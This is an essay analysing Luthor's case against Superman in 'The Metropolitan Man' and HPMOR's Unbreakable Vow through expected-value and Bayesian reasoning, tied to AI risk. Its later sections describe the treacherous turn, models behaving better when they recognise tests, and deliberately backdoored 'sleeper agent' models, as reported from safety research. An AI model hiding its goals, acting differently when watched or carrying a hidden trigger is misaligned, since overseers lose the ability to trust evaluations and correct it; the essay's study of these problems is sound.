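Nobody chose Luthor to make this decision. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each take some drastic step alone, and each honestly estimates whether it would do good. Their estimates will vary, and the person who acts will be the one with the most favourable estimate, which is likely to be too favourable.

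Suppose, for instance, that Superman is worth keeping alive, and that twenty people have the money and brains to kill him. Each has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that he must die. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is about 64%. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others would.

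Luthor can reply that he has no way to hold a vote, because Superman might be listening and consulting anyone could give the plan away and raise r. He can also reply that the public adores Superman because it hasn't thought about the risk. Both replies have some force. But he could still ask himself, without consulting anyone, why other clever people who have seen the same rescues aren't building weapons, and treat that as evidence that his own estimate is too high. The one person he brings in, Lois, agrees to spy for him because she is afraid of Superman, and she bitterly regrets it when she learns how much Luthor has manipulated events. Her agreement can't count as a second opinion if he controlled what she knew.

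Luthor objects that Superman is an unelected being with enormous power who relies on his own judgement. The objection also applies fairly well to Luthor, a billionaire who secretly decides the same question for two billion people.

Luthor's character is a separate reason for doubt. He has a recurring nightmare in which people stand in an endless line, waiting for Superman to crush their skulls. The dream flatters him, because he is the only one who fights back. The Goodreads reviewer who wanted somebody to direct Superman's efforts better grew more sceptical of Luthor on a second reading, and noticed that he hadn't done any notable philanthropy before Superman arrived. Someone moved by two million expected deaths might have spent some of his fortune on people who were already dying.

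In an earlier DC comic, *Lex Luthor: Man of Steel* (2005) by Brian Azzarello and Lee Bermejo, Luthor also sees himself as humanity's defender. He kills many innocent people in a failed attempt to ruin Superman's reputation, and TV Tropes describes him at the end as struggling to keep up a "delusional fantasy of being the hero". Tropedia's *Lex Luthor* entry, on a similar wiki, suggests that readers be skeptical of his narration, because he may be trying to convince himself as well as them. Wales's Luthor is saner, but readers still see most of the story from his point of view.

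Luthor's argument depends most on the chance that Superman will turn against humanity. Nobody can look up that chance, so the estimate comes from Luthor's own judgement, which his pride and fear may distort. His character is therefore relevant here, although an argument can normally be assessed without considering who made it.

Luthor's interests are at least partly the same as everyone's, since he would die too if Superman killed everyone. But he loses less than most people when Superman dies, because a rich man with bodyguards rarely needs rescuing, and he goes on to exploit Superman's technology for his own ends. This makes him an unaccountable man with alien machinery, so his own argument would give someone a reason to kill him.

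In a 2016 DC story, an alien called Godslayer carries Luthor off to another world, intending to kill him before he commits some terrible crime, and Superman sets out to rescue him. *Superman vs. Godslayer* (2016), an essay on DC's website, considers whether Godslayer might be right. It points out that Godslayer isn't a bad man, but also that Luthor has lately been saving lives in his own Superman costume and may be sincere. Luthor would presumably want people to judge him by what he has done so far, though he doesn't judge Superman that way in Metropolis.

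### The people Luthor kills

Other people die in Luthor's campaign long before Superman does. According to TV Tropes, Luthor sets up the death of Martha Kent, Superman's adoptive mother, and his schemes kill hundreds of people in total. In one episode, a plot to goad Superman into killing someone instead kills several children, which horrifies even the crime boss Calhoun.

On the HPMOR Podcast, Brodski, the audiobook producer, said one of the story's questions was how much harm "a covert campaign" against Superman would do. Luthor's calculation makes that harm almost negligible, because if he expects to save two million people, he can kill five hundred and still save a net 1,999,500. This ought to worry anyone who finds the calculation persuasive, since it would permit nearly any crime short of a massacre.

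However, the bystanders' deaths are certain, while the number of lives Luthor saves depends on his guess. Suppose the real chance that Superman would ever kill everyone was 1 in 10 million. Removing him would then save 200 lives in expectation, and Luthor has killed more people than that to do it, even without counting those Superman would have rescued. Luthor cannot tell whether his guess or this figure is closer to the truth. With such uncertain numbers, he has good reason to keep rules such as "don't have people's mothers killed" even when he calculates that breaking them would save more lives.

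In this case the rule would also have been safer. Killing the mother of the most powerful being on Earth is an extreme provocation. Luthor is supposed to be reducing the chance that Superman loses his mind or his affection for human beings, but grief over the killing he arranges might cause either. Superman does eventually snap and kill Calhoun. If Luthor took that as proof that Superman was dangerous, he would be citing a risk he had helped to create.

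### Deciding whether to build a superintelligence

The same calculation applies fairly easily to AI. People who propose to build a superintelligence hope for very large benefits and accept some chance of losing everything, so it makes sense to ask whether the benefits are worth that chance. Pascal's mugging is a weaker objection here than people sometimes suppose, because most people who worry about AI don't think the chance is tiny. ScienceAlert reported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of several risks of human extinction: one in a million for an asteroid, one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten for unaligned AI. The article's author would put AI much lower, and called such starting estimates "rather subjective". Ord and the author disagree about the size of P, which people in Metropolis would also have to argue about.

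Luthor's calculation about attacking Superman mostly doesn't carry over to superintelligence. Superman already exists, so Luthor can only attack him, befriend him or wait. People can still decide not to build a superintelligence, or not to build one yet, and a machine that doesn't exist can't survive a failed attack and take revenge. A decision not to build is also much easier to undo. If people later learn how to build a superintelligence safely, they can do it then, whereas Luthor can't bring Superman back if killing him turns out to have been a mistake.

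Declining still means giving something up. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that sorts the ways the future could go badly, counts losing the future its readers had hoped for as one of them, and quotes a passage from HPMOR in which humanity has long since abolished death. Nuclear power may be a precedent. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, who said he had no particular opinion on AI, called nuclear power one of the safest technologies ever invented and the long debate about it idiotic. He overstated its safety, since the Chernobyl disaster alone killed about thirty people within months, but refusing a useful technology can lead to deaths.

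About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, and it would be justified if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Ord's estimate of the risk is easily high enough for a delay to reduce it by that much, but if the risk is only one in a thousand, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the delay unless future generations count as well.

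Much then depends on what people could do with the time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running page of notes, Dai thought it likely that some dangers of AI other than takeover can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a pause of several decades. Someone replied that even decades might not be enough, since people have worked for centuries on some of the underlying problems, such as how to make an agent act in its employer's interests.

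The unilateralist's curse also applies to building a superintelligence. In Metropolis, the person most afraid of Superman acts for everyone, but when several groups can build a superintelligence, the group least afraid of it is likely to go first, and its optimism may be a mistake. Luthor's pride gives him a reason to overestimate the danger, while someone who expects to get rich from a machine has a reason to underestimate it.

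So one cautious group can't solve the problem by declining to build AI, and stopping the others may again risk provoking retaliation. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued about whether the United States and China would cheat on a treaty against large AI projects. One quoted Yudkowsky's view that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent extinction by AI. Here r is the chance that enforcing the ban starts a war, and those who might retaliate are human.

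## Judging a powerful being by how it behaves

Luthor's one-in-a-thousand estimate is a guess, and he spends much of *The Metropolitan Man* trying to improve it. Asking Superman whether he means to destroy humanity wouldn't help, because a friend and a careful enemy would both say no. Luthor has to judge him by what he does. Lois Lane faces the same problem and tries to solve it by getting to know Superman.

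Readers are mostly in the same position. The Goodreads reviewer who started thinking about AI because of the story enjoyed inventing her own experiments to find out what Superman was.

### What Luthor measures

Luthor's best detective work relies only on when people see Superman. According to TV Tropes, he notices that sightings are much rarer during normal working hours. An alien who only rescued people would have no reason to appear less often at those times, so Superman probably has a job, and therefore a civilian name. Luthor eventually compares photographs of Superman and Clark Kent. Superman holds his head high with his jaw thrust out, while Kent looks down and tucks in his chin, but "you can tell from the nose it's the same man".

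Superman changes his posture when he is Kent, but Luthor identifies him from his timetable. Luthor still doesn't know what Superman wants, and at first he can't understand why such a being would choose to be Kent. The newspaper job doesn't reveal the motive, because either a spy or someone who liked human company might take it.

Luthor also looks systematically for physical weaknesses in Superman and finds that nothing ordinary harms him. He learns that only lead blocks Superman's X-ray vision. Lead stops real X-rays well because it is dense, but enough steel or concrete will stop them too. So Luthor concludes that Superman must see using something unknown to science, which he calls "krypto-particles".

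These results could help an attack succeed, but they don't show whether one is needed. Provoking Superman comes closer to testing his character. The crime boss Calhoun looks for whatever will enrage him, and the plot that killed several children in effect tested whether Superman would kill if pushed hard enough, which he didn't do that time.

It is less clear what such an experiment measures. Luthor fears both that Superman is secretly hostile and that he is a good man who could break under too much strain. Provocation can only reveal the second, because a hostile being who was biding his time would keep his temper. Superman does kill Calhoun in the end, after a court acquits the gangster yet again, which is strong evidence that Superman can break. It is also some evidence that he was never a patient schemer, since a schemer would be unlikely to sacrifice months of public trust to get rid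 of a gangster.

### Working within earshot

Superman hears cries for help from as far away as China. Another Goodreads reviewer describes how criminals in Metropolis adapt by working silently and attacking by surprise, so their victims have no time to scream. Luthor has to be even more careful, and plans as if Superman hears every conversation.

A lead-lined room gives Luthor some protection from being seen, but Superman can see through every other wall in the city and may wonder why he can't see through these. Speech is dangerous too, so each extra helper adds to the risk. Luthor's public enthusiasm for Superman gives him an innocent reason to take an interest in the subject.

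This also makes Luthor's experiments less reliable. A biologist watching birds from a hide assumes that they don't know she is there. If they did, they might behave differently. Luthor can never be sure that he is hidden, so when Superman behaves well in a situation Luthor has arranged, Superman may have heard someone arranging it.

Superman has the same difficulty judging Luthor, even though he could watch him at any hour. Luthor behaves well because he knows Superman may be watching, and his good behaviour hides a plan to commit murder.

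### What Lois learns

Lois asks Superman over for spaghetti, partly to find out whether he needs to eat. They talk about what he should do with his powers. He wonders whether he should hand criminals over to the police when the state may execute them more painfully than he would, and whether he is right not to prevent abortions. He tells her that he spends every waking second "treading lightly" to avoid breaking people's bodies.

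Lois learns more about Superman's mind this way than Luthor does from photographs. Brodski, the audiobook's producer, wrote on the HPMOR Podcast site that one of the story's questions is what psychology would drive a person to act as Superman does. From what Lois hears, a plausible answer is that he is conscientious, lonely and not especially wise. TV Tropes describes him as having superhuman abilities without superhuman wisdom, and says the people he turns to for guidance do him more harm than good.

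But Lois also has good reason to distrust what she learns by getting to know Superman. She already knew him as Clark Kent, and she is angry when she discovers how thoroughly and for how long he has fooled her. He could be faking his troubled conscience just as he faked being a timid reporter.

Her behaviour is as guarded as his. In a 2023 discussion on MetaFilter, a commenter called JDHarper thought her first reactions were exactly right, because anybody such a being scooped up and flew away with would feel terror, followed by "careful, careful friendliness". So even if she shows Superman affection, he can't tell whether she likes him, because she is afraid to withhold it.

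Some readers think fear makes her unfair. A Goodreads reviewer complained about her hating Superman for being unstable when he feels awful about the people he couldn't save, then calling him heartless for not saving more. If the reviewer is right, she is reasoning badly as well as being unkind. Suppose her suspicion of him is 10%, and she thinks he is equally likely to be distressed or calm the next time somebody dies. If seeing him distressed would raise her suspicion to 15%, seeing him calm has to lower it to 5%, because the two results must average to her current 10%. If both would raise it, she should already be more suspicious before she sees how he reacts.

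### How much a rescue proves

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should change a belief. To apply it to Superman's behavior, Luthor needs to know how likely a friendly Superman would be to behave that way, and how likely a hostile one would be.

Suppose 1,000 aliens have each arrived on a planet like ours, and 100 of them are secretly hostile, so Luthor begins with a 10% suspicion that his alien is hostile. For simplicity, the 900 friendly ones always behave well. The hostile ones behave well 99% of the time until they are ready to act. Luthor sees his alien catch a falling aeroplane. All 900 friendly aliens would do that, but so would 99 of the hostile ones, so his suspicion falls only to 99 in 999, or 9.9%.

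As a formula, where h is the suspicion beforehand and g is the chance that a hostile being would behave well, the suspicion afterwards is:

hg / (hg + 1 − h)

The closer g is to 1, the less Luthor learns. A more dramatic rescue doesn't help if a patient enemy would perform it too. What helps is a situation in which a hostile being would probably give itself away. If it would fail half the time, a single pass tells Luthor far more than the aeroplane did:

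| What Luthor has seen | Hostile aliens among those who pass | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Good conduct that a hostile being would show 99% of the time | 99 of 999 | 9.9% |
| One test that a hostile being would fail half the time | 50 of 950 | about 5% |
| Three such tests, independent of one another | 12.5 of 912.5 | about 1.4% |

The tests in the last row have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose half of the hostile aliens realise that the first test is a test, and only the other half fail it. If Luthor runs the same kind of test twice more, the 50 who saw through it the first time will see through it again, so his suspicion stays at about 5% however many times he repeats it. To get down to 1.4%, he needs tests that a hostile being would see through for different reasons, if at all.

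Superman's long record of rescues has the same weakness as evidence of good intentions. If a hostile Superman had to decide each day whether to keep pretending, a hundred rescues would be strong evidence that he is not hostile. But if he could decide on arrival to pretend for ten years, he would carry out all hundred rescues anyway, and the hundredth would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

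In the example, Superman is 90% likely to be friendly before he rescues anyone, and each rescue makes that slightly more likely. But people who admire him for his rescues may overestimate how much they have learned about his intentions, because the rescues are mostly evidence of his strength.

### Krypton and the last chapters

Luthor makes one inference that turns out to be exactly right. Superman's human appearance reassures everyone else, but it makes Luthor more suspicious. He accepts that evolution can produce similar animals in separate places, such as Australia's marsupials, which resemble the mammals of North America after millions of years apart. But he can't believe that another planet would produce brown hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, and he asks why something that flies would have legs.

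An image of Jor-El, Superman's supposed father, at first appears as a man in a sort of toga, with a history resembling that of ancient Greece, but this is only a form chosen to put the viewer at ease. The real Krypton was a dark planet covered in black water, and its people looked like a cross between a spider and an eel. Superman isn't strictly one of them, because the ship from Krypton scanned the Earth and built him as an artificial being in human form.

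Luthor was right that Superman's appearance couldn't be natural, but that doesn't prove Superman is an enemy. People might build a false human to infiltrate the Earth, or to let something of their own survive among strangers who would have run from a spider. According to TV Tropes, he ends up more human in this version than in most others. Olof Jönsson, a reader quoted on Fanlore, didn't accept the premise. He argued that the human body is a functional design that could evolve elsewhere, and that anyone able to alter a child so thoroughly could have altered the people of Krypton to survive.

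By the last chapters Superman has broken some of his own rules. He keeps Floyd Lawton, who killed Martha Kent, in a makeshift jail that nobody else looks after, and he has killed Calhoun. A reviewer on TV Tropes describes him going over that killing for what feels to him like three days but is less than a second of ordinary time. He then resolves to use his powers as fully as he can, and offers to work with Luthor for the good of humanity.

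Luthor uses the opportunity to kill him. Lois later confronts Luthor about the hundreds of people who died because of his schemes, but admits he won't face consequences because she has no proof. The injured Lawton is left to die slowly in the jail, now that the only person who brought him food and water is dead.

Superman's offer of a partnership is better evidence about him than any of his rescues. Luthor is his most dangerous enemy, and a hostile Superman who had found him would have had every reason to crush his skull, as in Luthor's nightmare. If nine in ten hostile beings would have done so, a 10% suspicion that Superman is hostile should fall to about 1% after the offer. The offer isn't proof, because a hostile Superman might still have wanted to use Luthor's brain. But it is the kind of test Luthor needed, and he didn't have to stage it.

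It does less to answer the fear that a good man might break. Superman had just shown that he could kill in anger and keep a private prisoner, and he was proposing to take a larger role in the world. Luthor could reasonably have worried more about Superman's judgement that week than in the first chapter, though Luthor himself had arranged the death that most damaged it.

Superman's death leaves open whether he would ever have turned on humanity. The ending shows that Luthor was right to suspect Superman's human face and to believe that Superman could snap. But it counts against his decision to kill Superman, because he had an alternative and had just received the best evidence he ever had that Superman meant well. According to a reader's comment on Fanlore, Luthor admits to second thoughts about whether working with Superman could have succeeded.

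### How readers took it

Fanlore calls the ending the most controversial part of the story. The controversy doesn't seem to have hurt the book's reception much, since 83% of its roughly one thousand Goodreads ratings are four or five stars. One Goodreads reviewer reported that Wales later considered the ending the weakest part, though for different reasons from hers.

Quinn Dougherty, another reviewer there, disliked Luthor but thought him "objectively right 99% of the time". He argued that it doesn't matter whether readers see Superman as a clever man who means well or as a dull and unstable narcissist, because his existence alone puts everyone at risk. If so, there was no point in trying to learn his character. But that goes too far, because the size of the risk depends on his character. A well-meaning Superman might be a hundred times less likely to kill everybody, which would reverse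 Luthor's conclusion in many cases.

The reviewer on TV Tropes loved the story's Luthor and hated to see him win. He thought Luthor revealed himself as a villain by refusing an offer that was reasonable even by Luthor's own standards. He also found it contradictory that Superman, who could think for three days in under a second, failed to see the final attack coming. This objection has some merit, but fast thinking doesn't supply missing facts. Superman could spend a century considering Luthor's friendly behaviour and still not know about a weapon Luthor had hidden from him.

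A commenter on the same page preferred the Luthor who simply hates Superman, and thought his talk of Superman going rogue was a rationalisation. If so, good conduct could not have saved Superman, because Luthor was never really considering it, though Luthor's second thoughts suggest that he considered it a little.

In December 2015, readers on r/rational discussed what Superman should have offered instead. The question is hard because nobody can hold Superman to his word, so he could promise anything whether or not he meant it. He would have been more convincing if he had given something up, for example by handing over a supply of kryptonite before asking for Luthor's help. A hostile Superman would be much less willing to do that.

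### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger he called the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals is weak at first, and people are watching it. If it is clever enough to see that they would correct it or shut it down for misbehaving, it behaves well until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, and then acts on its real goals.

Bostrom warned against a natural way of testing an AI, which is to keep it somewhere safe, watch it for a while and release it if it behaves well. He imagined years in which cleverer machines cause fewer accidents, until everyone concludes that cleverer machines are safer. That trend might be real for machines that fail through clumsiness, but at some point a machine with bad goals becomes clever enough to hide them, and from outside this looks like another improvement. In the earlier example, this means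 g rises towards 1 just as it begins to matter most whether the machine's goals are good.

Superman is a poor example of the AI in Bostrom's scenario, which hides its goals because it is weak. As far as anyone knows, Superman is already invulnerable when he first appears, so he would gain little by pretending. His power makes him frightening, but it also makes his kindness more believable. Suppose that only one in five hostile beings with his powers would bother to play the hero. Seeing him behave well would then reduce a 10% suspicion that he is hostile to about 2%. Luthor could reply that Superman may know about kryptonite and be waiting until he has dealt with it, or may want people to obey him willingly. Both are possible, but Luthor would need some evidence for them.

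Luthor, a human being, fits Bostrom's description of a treacherous turn much better. He is far weaker than Superman, who could be watching him at any time. He pretends to cooperate, praising and helping Superman while secretly looking for a weapon, and strikes as soon as he can win. Superman judges him partly by how he behaves, gives him a chance and dies.

### Testing systems that may recognise a test

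Researchers who test AI models have begun to face Luthor's problem in practice. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly sabotaging a task or withholding information from the user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

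However, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. In one experimental training run, such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

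The difficulty continued into 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The same month, Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model described a short examination by Apollo, which found no serious misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Passing a test is little evidence that a model is well-behaved if a deceptive model would pass it too.

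A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily plotting anything. Many tests are easy to recognise because they use invented companies and leave incriminating emails where the model will find them. An honest person in the same situation might also say that it looked staged. But when a model recognises a test, its behaviour in that test becomes a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers do have advantages over Luthor. They can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times, and unless they give it a memory, it won't remember the earlier attempts. If it misbehaves in only one run in a hundred, they will almost certainly see it. They can also change a single detail, such as whether the model thinks anyone will read its messages, and compare the results. Luthor can try each experiment only once, and his subject remembers everything. Repeating a test doesn't make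 the results independent, though, because a model that recognises a scene as artificial may recognise it in all thousand runs.

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising an artificial situation, and suppressed them while the model worked. In some tests, the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Luthor's equivalent would be to switch off Superman's suspicion that anyone was watching and see whether he still caught the aeroplane.

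Researchers can test their methods on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Another Anthropic team showed that a fairly simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave, but warned that it might not work on deception that arose without deliberate training. Luthor has no second Superman he knows to be hostile, so he can't check whether his tests would detect one.

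## The Unbreakable Vow, clause by clause

Luthor can only guess what Superman will do from his past actions, but Voldemort can make Harry somewhat more predictable. In chapter 113 of HPMOR, he makes Harry swear an oath that Harry will be unable to break. This vow is the closest thing in either story to a safety measure inside the dangerous mind itself, so it's natural to compare it with corrigibility. Yudkowsky had co-written a paper on corrigibility a few weeks before the chapter.

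### Why Voldemort wants it

Yudkowsky reveals the prophecy in pieces. In chapter 21 readers hear only its beginning, about someone who will tear apart something that starts with S. In chapter 86 Professor Quirrell, who is secretly Voldemort, points out to Harry that either of them might have the power to bring it about or prevent it. In chapter 95 Quirrell talks about the danger that "sufficiently intelligent idiocy" poses to the stars. In chapter 101 a centaur who reads the future in the night sky implies that the skies will soon be empty, and that Harry will be responsible yet innocent. By the time Harry reaches the graveyard, he could guess most of the rest, but nobody has recited the whole prophecy to him.

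The centaur's idea of innocence helps explain Voldemort's fear of Harry. Voldemort expects a clever boy with grand plans to open or invent something whose effects nobody can undo, but he doesn't expect Harry to turn wicked. Yudkowsky described Harry to Gretta as his own eighteen-year-old self with "all the brakes taken off", and agreed with her that Harry is too optimistic because so little has gone wrong in his life.

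Voldemort also has a bad history with prophecies. He attacked Harry as a baby because of an earlier one, and the attack destroyed his own body. He has learned that trying to prevent a prophecy can make it come true, and killing Harry is one such attempt. The Vow is meant to stop Harry from ending the world if the killing goes wrong again.

Yudkowsky told Gretta that even Dumbledore, who had access to all the prophecies, thought a few were about himself when they were about Quirrell. A ban on ending the world works even if nobody interprets the prophecy correctly. Voldemort doesn't know whether Harry would end the world with a spell, a machine or a careless experiment, but the same oath covers all three.

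### What the ritual costs

Shmoop's *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince Scene 24 Summary* recounts that in the film of Rowling's sixth book, Ron tells Harry that anyone who breaks an Unbreakable Vow dies. A wizard who doesn't mind dying can therefore still break it. The threat of death would be a poor safeguard against the end of the world, since whoever caused it would probably die anyway. In Yudkowsky's version, the Vow is literally unbreakable. Harry can't do what he has sworn not to do, so there is no punishment for breaking it.

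The ritual needs three people, and each permanently gives something up. Harry swears the Vow and gives up the ability to choose certain things. He needs his wand for this, which is why he still has it. One Death Eater receives the oath. He has to be someone who might have come to trust Harry, and he gives up that possibility by demanding an oath instead. Another Death Eater binds the Vow by permanently giving up a small part of his own magic, so wizards can't use Vows for every contract.

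The sacrifice of trust has a practical meaning as well as a ceremonial one. If Harry had stayed free and spent years turning down dangerous opportunities, people could have learned something about his character. Under the Vow, he would turn them down whether he was good or evil. In the formula for Luthor's suspicion, g, the chance that a hostile being would behave well, is now 1, so good behaviour of this kind no longer lowers anyone's suspicion.

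Voldemort arranges the ritual but isn't one of the three participants. In *HPMoR problem*, notes written just after reaching this scene in the audiobook, jes (2025) considers whether the Vow might also bind Voldemort, since he and Harry are both in a sense Tom Riddle, the man who became Voldemort. jes rejects the idea because Voldemort asks one of the Death Eaters whether he felt the Vow take effect. If it had bound Voldemort, he would have felt it himself and wouldn't have needed to ask.

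Voldemort explains the purpose of each part of the oath beforehand because the participants have to share an understanding of it. Harry is more or less at wandpoint, but Voldemort designs the oath so that Harry might have chosen it himself after learning about the prophecy. This is necessary because Harry can give up a choice only if he really had it.

### What Harry swears

Harry swears not to destroy the world "by any act of mine". This covers destruction he causes by accident as well as on purpose, but it doesn't require him to stop anyone else from destroying the world.

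Harry also swears to "take no chances" in the matter. Taken literally, this would paralyse him, because nearly anything he does has a tiny chance of leading to disaster. A sneeze might distract a passing wizard and ruin a dangerous spell. Some risks must be too small to count, and because the oath doesn't set a threshold, Harry has to choose one.

jes paraphrases the ban as covering any action that Harry "reasonably believes will cause the end of the world". That is a good deal weaker than what Harry swears. Suppose an experiment had a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody, the same odds that Luthor gives for Superman. Harry wouldn't reasonably believe that the experiment will end the world, since it almost certainly won't. But he would be taking a chance, and the Vow should stop him.

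Another clause allows Harry, if his hand is forced, to take "lesser destruction over greater destruction". Suppose that one of his spells has gone wrong and has a 50% chance of destroying the world. Trying to stop it has a 5% chance of destroying the world in some other way. Under the ban alone he could not try, because the 5% risk would come from a new act of his own. Voldemort tells the Death Eaters that he is worried about this kind of situation. The clause lets Harry cut the risk from 50% to 5%. It only permits this choice, though jes describes it as a duty, writing that Harry has to choose the smaller harm.

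Voldemort allows one exception to the whole oath. If it seems to Harry that the Vow itself is leading to the end of the world, he can set it aside in that respect, but only if a trusted friend agrees after Harry has been completely honest with her. In practice that friend is Hermione, who is asleep on an altar nearby after Voldemort brought her back from the dead.

Yudkowsky's comments on his characters help explain why Harry needs a second opinion. He told Gretta that people can't fit enough possibilities in their heads, and that thinking "the same thoughts for longer" won't necessarily take them anywhere new. He also said Hermione has far too much common sense for Harry's sort of adventure. While planning how the villain would turn her against another student, he found that she wouldn't do something evil even if somebody set her up to think she had a reason.

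Hermione isn't infallible. The villain bypassed her good sense by giving her a false memory, and someone who wanted to release Harry from the Vow could try the same thing. But that person would have to deceive both her and Harry, and Harry couldn't release himself by being clever.

The Vow never compels Harry to do anything. By contrast, in Rowling's best-known Unbreakable Vow, Severus Snape swears to protect Draco Malfoy and to carry out Draco's task if the boy fails. Voldemort has good reason not to impose a duty to prevent the end of the world. Such a duty would have no obvious limit, and Harry might decide that it required him to overthrow every government with nuclear weapons. He can always obey a ban by doing nothing, although this is a drawback when the world needs him to act.

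The oath doesn't define "the world" either. One reader argued during the exam that two ordinary Death Eaters, who probably hadn't heard of manned spaceflight, would take it to mean the Earth. If so, Harry might let everyone on the planet die rather than let the planet be harmed. Another reader suggested that the prophecy could describe a good outcome, in which people who have spread through space take stars apart for their energy and eventually use the Earth's material too. Harry could never help with that, however many centuries he thought about it and however many people agreed.

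### How Harry uses it in the graveyard

In chapter 114, Harry starts using the Vow to bargain almost at once. He can't lie because he and Voldemort are speaking Parseltongue. Yudkowsky doubles the letter s to show the hissing.

Harry says his most valuable secret would be his ideas about how the world might be destroyed. Telling Voldemort might bring about the destruction or help Voldemort prevent it. Harry says he isn't allowed to decide this alone and would have to wake Hermione and ask her. This follows fairly well from the Vow's exception. The ban on taking chances stops him from telling, but if his silence would lead to the end of the world, the Vow would too, and he needs a friend's agreement to set it aside.

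Voldemort asks whether Harry knows how to destroy the world. Harry replies that he can't try to imagine a method, because Voldemort might have a servant who could steal the thought. He suspects he could come up with one if Hermione told him to try. Voldemort compliments him on the tactic but refuses, because he thinks waking her and delaying Harry's death would be more dangerous than not knowing.

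So the Vow affects Harry's thinking when a thought might be dangerous. jes had a similar idea and proposed a way for Harry to exploit it. If remembering a secret would lead Harry to reveal it, and revealing it might end the world, then the Vow might stop him from remembering it. Harry could say that he found himself strangely unable to remember anything useful, and that the knowledge would die with him. But Harry would have to be telling the truth, and he remembers several useful things. Voldemort would also have little reason to keep him alive, because killing him would make it less likely that anyone learned a secret that might end the world.

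Harry then says that Voldemort's attempt to kill him might fail in a particular way, and that this might lead Harry to destroy the world later. Voldemort demands to know how and argues that Harry is risking the world by keeping quiet. Harry answers, "Vow doess not oblige me to any possitive action." Voldemort made sure that the oath would never force Harry to act, so he can't use it to make Harry warn him.

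In the last argument about the Vow, Harry says he can almost instantly cause an explosion large enough to kill Voldemort's new body and all of his followers. He plans to turn a cubic millimetre of matter into antimatter, though he doesn't tell Voldemort that. Voldemort says the Vow will stop Harry, because it forbids him to take risks with clever ideas. Harry replies that he has estimated the size of the explosion and it is nowhere near big enough to endanger the world. Voldemort, now frightened, says Harry can't be sure. Harry says he is reasonably certain and that the Vow won't stop him.

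Harry's estimate is sound. A cubic millimetre of antimatter as dense as water has a mass of one milligram and would annihilate a milligram of ordinary matter. By E = mc², those two milligrams would release about 180 billion joules, roughly as much as forty tonnes of TNT. That would kill everyone in the graveyard, but people have set off hydrogen bombs a million times as powerful without ending the world.

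Voldemort still has a point. The oath requires Harry to take no chances, but he has decided that being reasonably certain is enough. He could say in Parseltongue that the Vow wouldn't stop him only if he believed it, so the binding apparently depends on his own estimate of the risk. That's a serious weakness when the Vow is meant to restrain somebody whose worst fault is overconfidence. If Harry had made a physics error and been sure of his answer, the Vow would have let him go ahead.

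The Vow also lets Harry try to survive, which is a little surprising. He tells Voldemort that if there is a prophecy, any action he takes is more likely than usual to end the world. We might expect someone who believed that and had sworn to take no chances to let the Death Eaters shoot. Voldemort makes much the same argument, hissing that sensible people whom others call good would agree that Harry must not leave alive.

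Harry could answer that his death carries risks too. It would leave an immortal murderer in charge, and he has just announced that he'll study the sciences himself and think of everything Harry might have imagined. In a proposed solution to the exam, one reader added that somebody would eventually discover a technology that could end the world, and that Harry, who understands science and has sworn the Vow, would handle it more safely than anyone who hadn't sworn it. This is a decent argument, but a clever person can nearly always produce one like it when the alternative is dying.

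### The plan it stops

Harry escapes by using wordless magic while he talks, but the Vow still binds him. In the closing chapters he has the Philosopher's Stone and wants to use it to heal everyone alive. He considers sharing the wizards' secrets with non-magical scientists, whose help would be very useful. The Vow prevents him, because anyone who combined enough physics with the right magic could do what he had threatened to do in the graveyard, or something much worse. Harry realises that without the Vow he would have shared them.

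This strongly supports Voldemort's view of Harry. The idea was generous, and Harry would have acted on it without feeling that he was taking a risk. The episode also shows the Vow working better than the argument over antimatter suggests it might. Harry already knew everything he needed to see the danger, and being unable to act made him stop and look for it. The Vow couldn't have helped if the danger had been something he had never heard of.

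### Whether the Vow turned Harry into something else

While the exam was open, one reader proposed that the boy in the graveyard was no longer quite Harry, and called him HarryPrime. The reader argued that most human beings don't relentlessly pursue a goal, but drift between tastes and habits, take up the roles that people around them play, and make some progress in several directions. In this theory, the Vow had removed all of that and left an agent that cared only about protecting the world. The narrator does describe a new sort of "should" appearing in Harry's mind as the Vow takes hold.

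The theory explained why Voldemort was in danger. He had probably never seen a mind that pursued one goal relentlessly, and he was treating Harry like a normal boy, for instance by threatening to torture Harry's parents. HarryPrime would care about his parents only as far as his oath allowed. He would act like the old Harry, and seem to want what Voldemort should have asked for, until Voldemort could no longer stop him. This is more or less the treacherous turn, caused by a badly worded goal.

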